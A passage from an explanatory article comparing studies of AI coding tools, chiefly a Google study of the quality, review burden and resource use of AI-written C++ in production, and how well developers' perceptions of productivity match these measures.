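Both studies cover tools from 2024 and early 2025. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, August 2026), a newer study by Google researchers, follows AI-written code into production. It analyses 3.52 million code changes from April 2025 to April 2026 and examines 10.46 million lines of C++, a language often used where speed matters, in more detail. Google sells AI coding tools, but it also pays for any inefficiency in its own code.

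As code is written, Google's systems record whether it came from a person or an AI tool, so the researchers didn't have to infer AI use from a file, as He and colleagues did, or guess it from the finished code. Over the year, AI's share of new code rose from 29% to 69%.

Per line of code, AI-written C++ had 23% more warnings about efficiency and 8% more about maintainability, but 6% fewer about correctness and safety. Nearly all of the excess in the largest maintainability category came from two checks on how files refer to one another. The AI tools also wrote about twice as many explicit loops and used Google's shared, well-optimised libraries less.

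| After the developer submits the change | AI-written compared with human-written |
|---|---|
| Comments from reviewers | 1.39 times as many |
| Comment threads that block approval | 1.92 times as many |
| Time until the change is merged | 1.19 times as long |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times as often |
| Changes later reversed | About 0.9 times as often |

These figures suggest that Google's reviewers and automated checks catch most serious faults, but that doing so takes more work before release. However, Tran and colleagues did not adjust the comparisons for the size of the change, and AI-written changes were much larger (a median of 89 lines against 33). Longer changes attract more comments, so reviewers may not have commented more per line. The lower rate of reversals suggests fewer serious breakages, but slow or awkward code can stay in place for years without anyone reversing it.

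Some of the drawbacks appeared only after release. Over the year, computing power use grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for functions written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. The study is observational, so AI may have been writing different kinds of functions. It also pools a year of changing models, so it can't show whether the newest ones have the same weaknesses.

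At least some of the weaknesses are easy to reduce. In a separate test, Tran and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite 50 C++ functions. When the instructions named the efficiency problems to avoid, the agent's code had 11% fewer warnings about such problems than with the basic instructions, and scored higher for efficiency. Teams that know which faults their tools tend to produce can therefore prevent some of them before code review.

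### Neither main study refutes the surveys

He et al. did not ask developers anything, so their study can't show whether the people who felt faster with Cursor also thought their code was better. A developer on one of these projects could truthfully report that AI had improved the functions she wrote, even if warnings across the whole project rose by 30%. DORA asked developers about their own experience, so a project-wide count of warnings doesn't contradict their answers.

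After finishing, participants in the trial rated ten statements, including "I was a productive programmer while completing the task" and "The code I wrote was of high quality". The researchers combined all ten ratings into a single score for perceived productivity, as Ziegler and colleagues had done for Copilot, and did not report how answers to these two statements were related. In the first phase, habitual AI users who worked with AI finished faster and had higher scores. This is weak evidence that they judged their speed accurately, because the researchers had chosen the AI group partly for its favourable opinion of AI.

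In the second phase, developers who extended AI-assisted code gave an average score of 3.95 out of 5, and the others gave 4.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Correlating each participant's responses to the two statements would show whether people who felt productive also thought well of their code, but only for a single task they had just finished.
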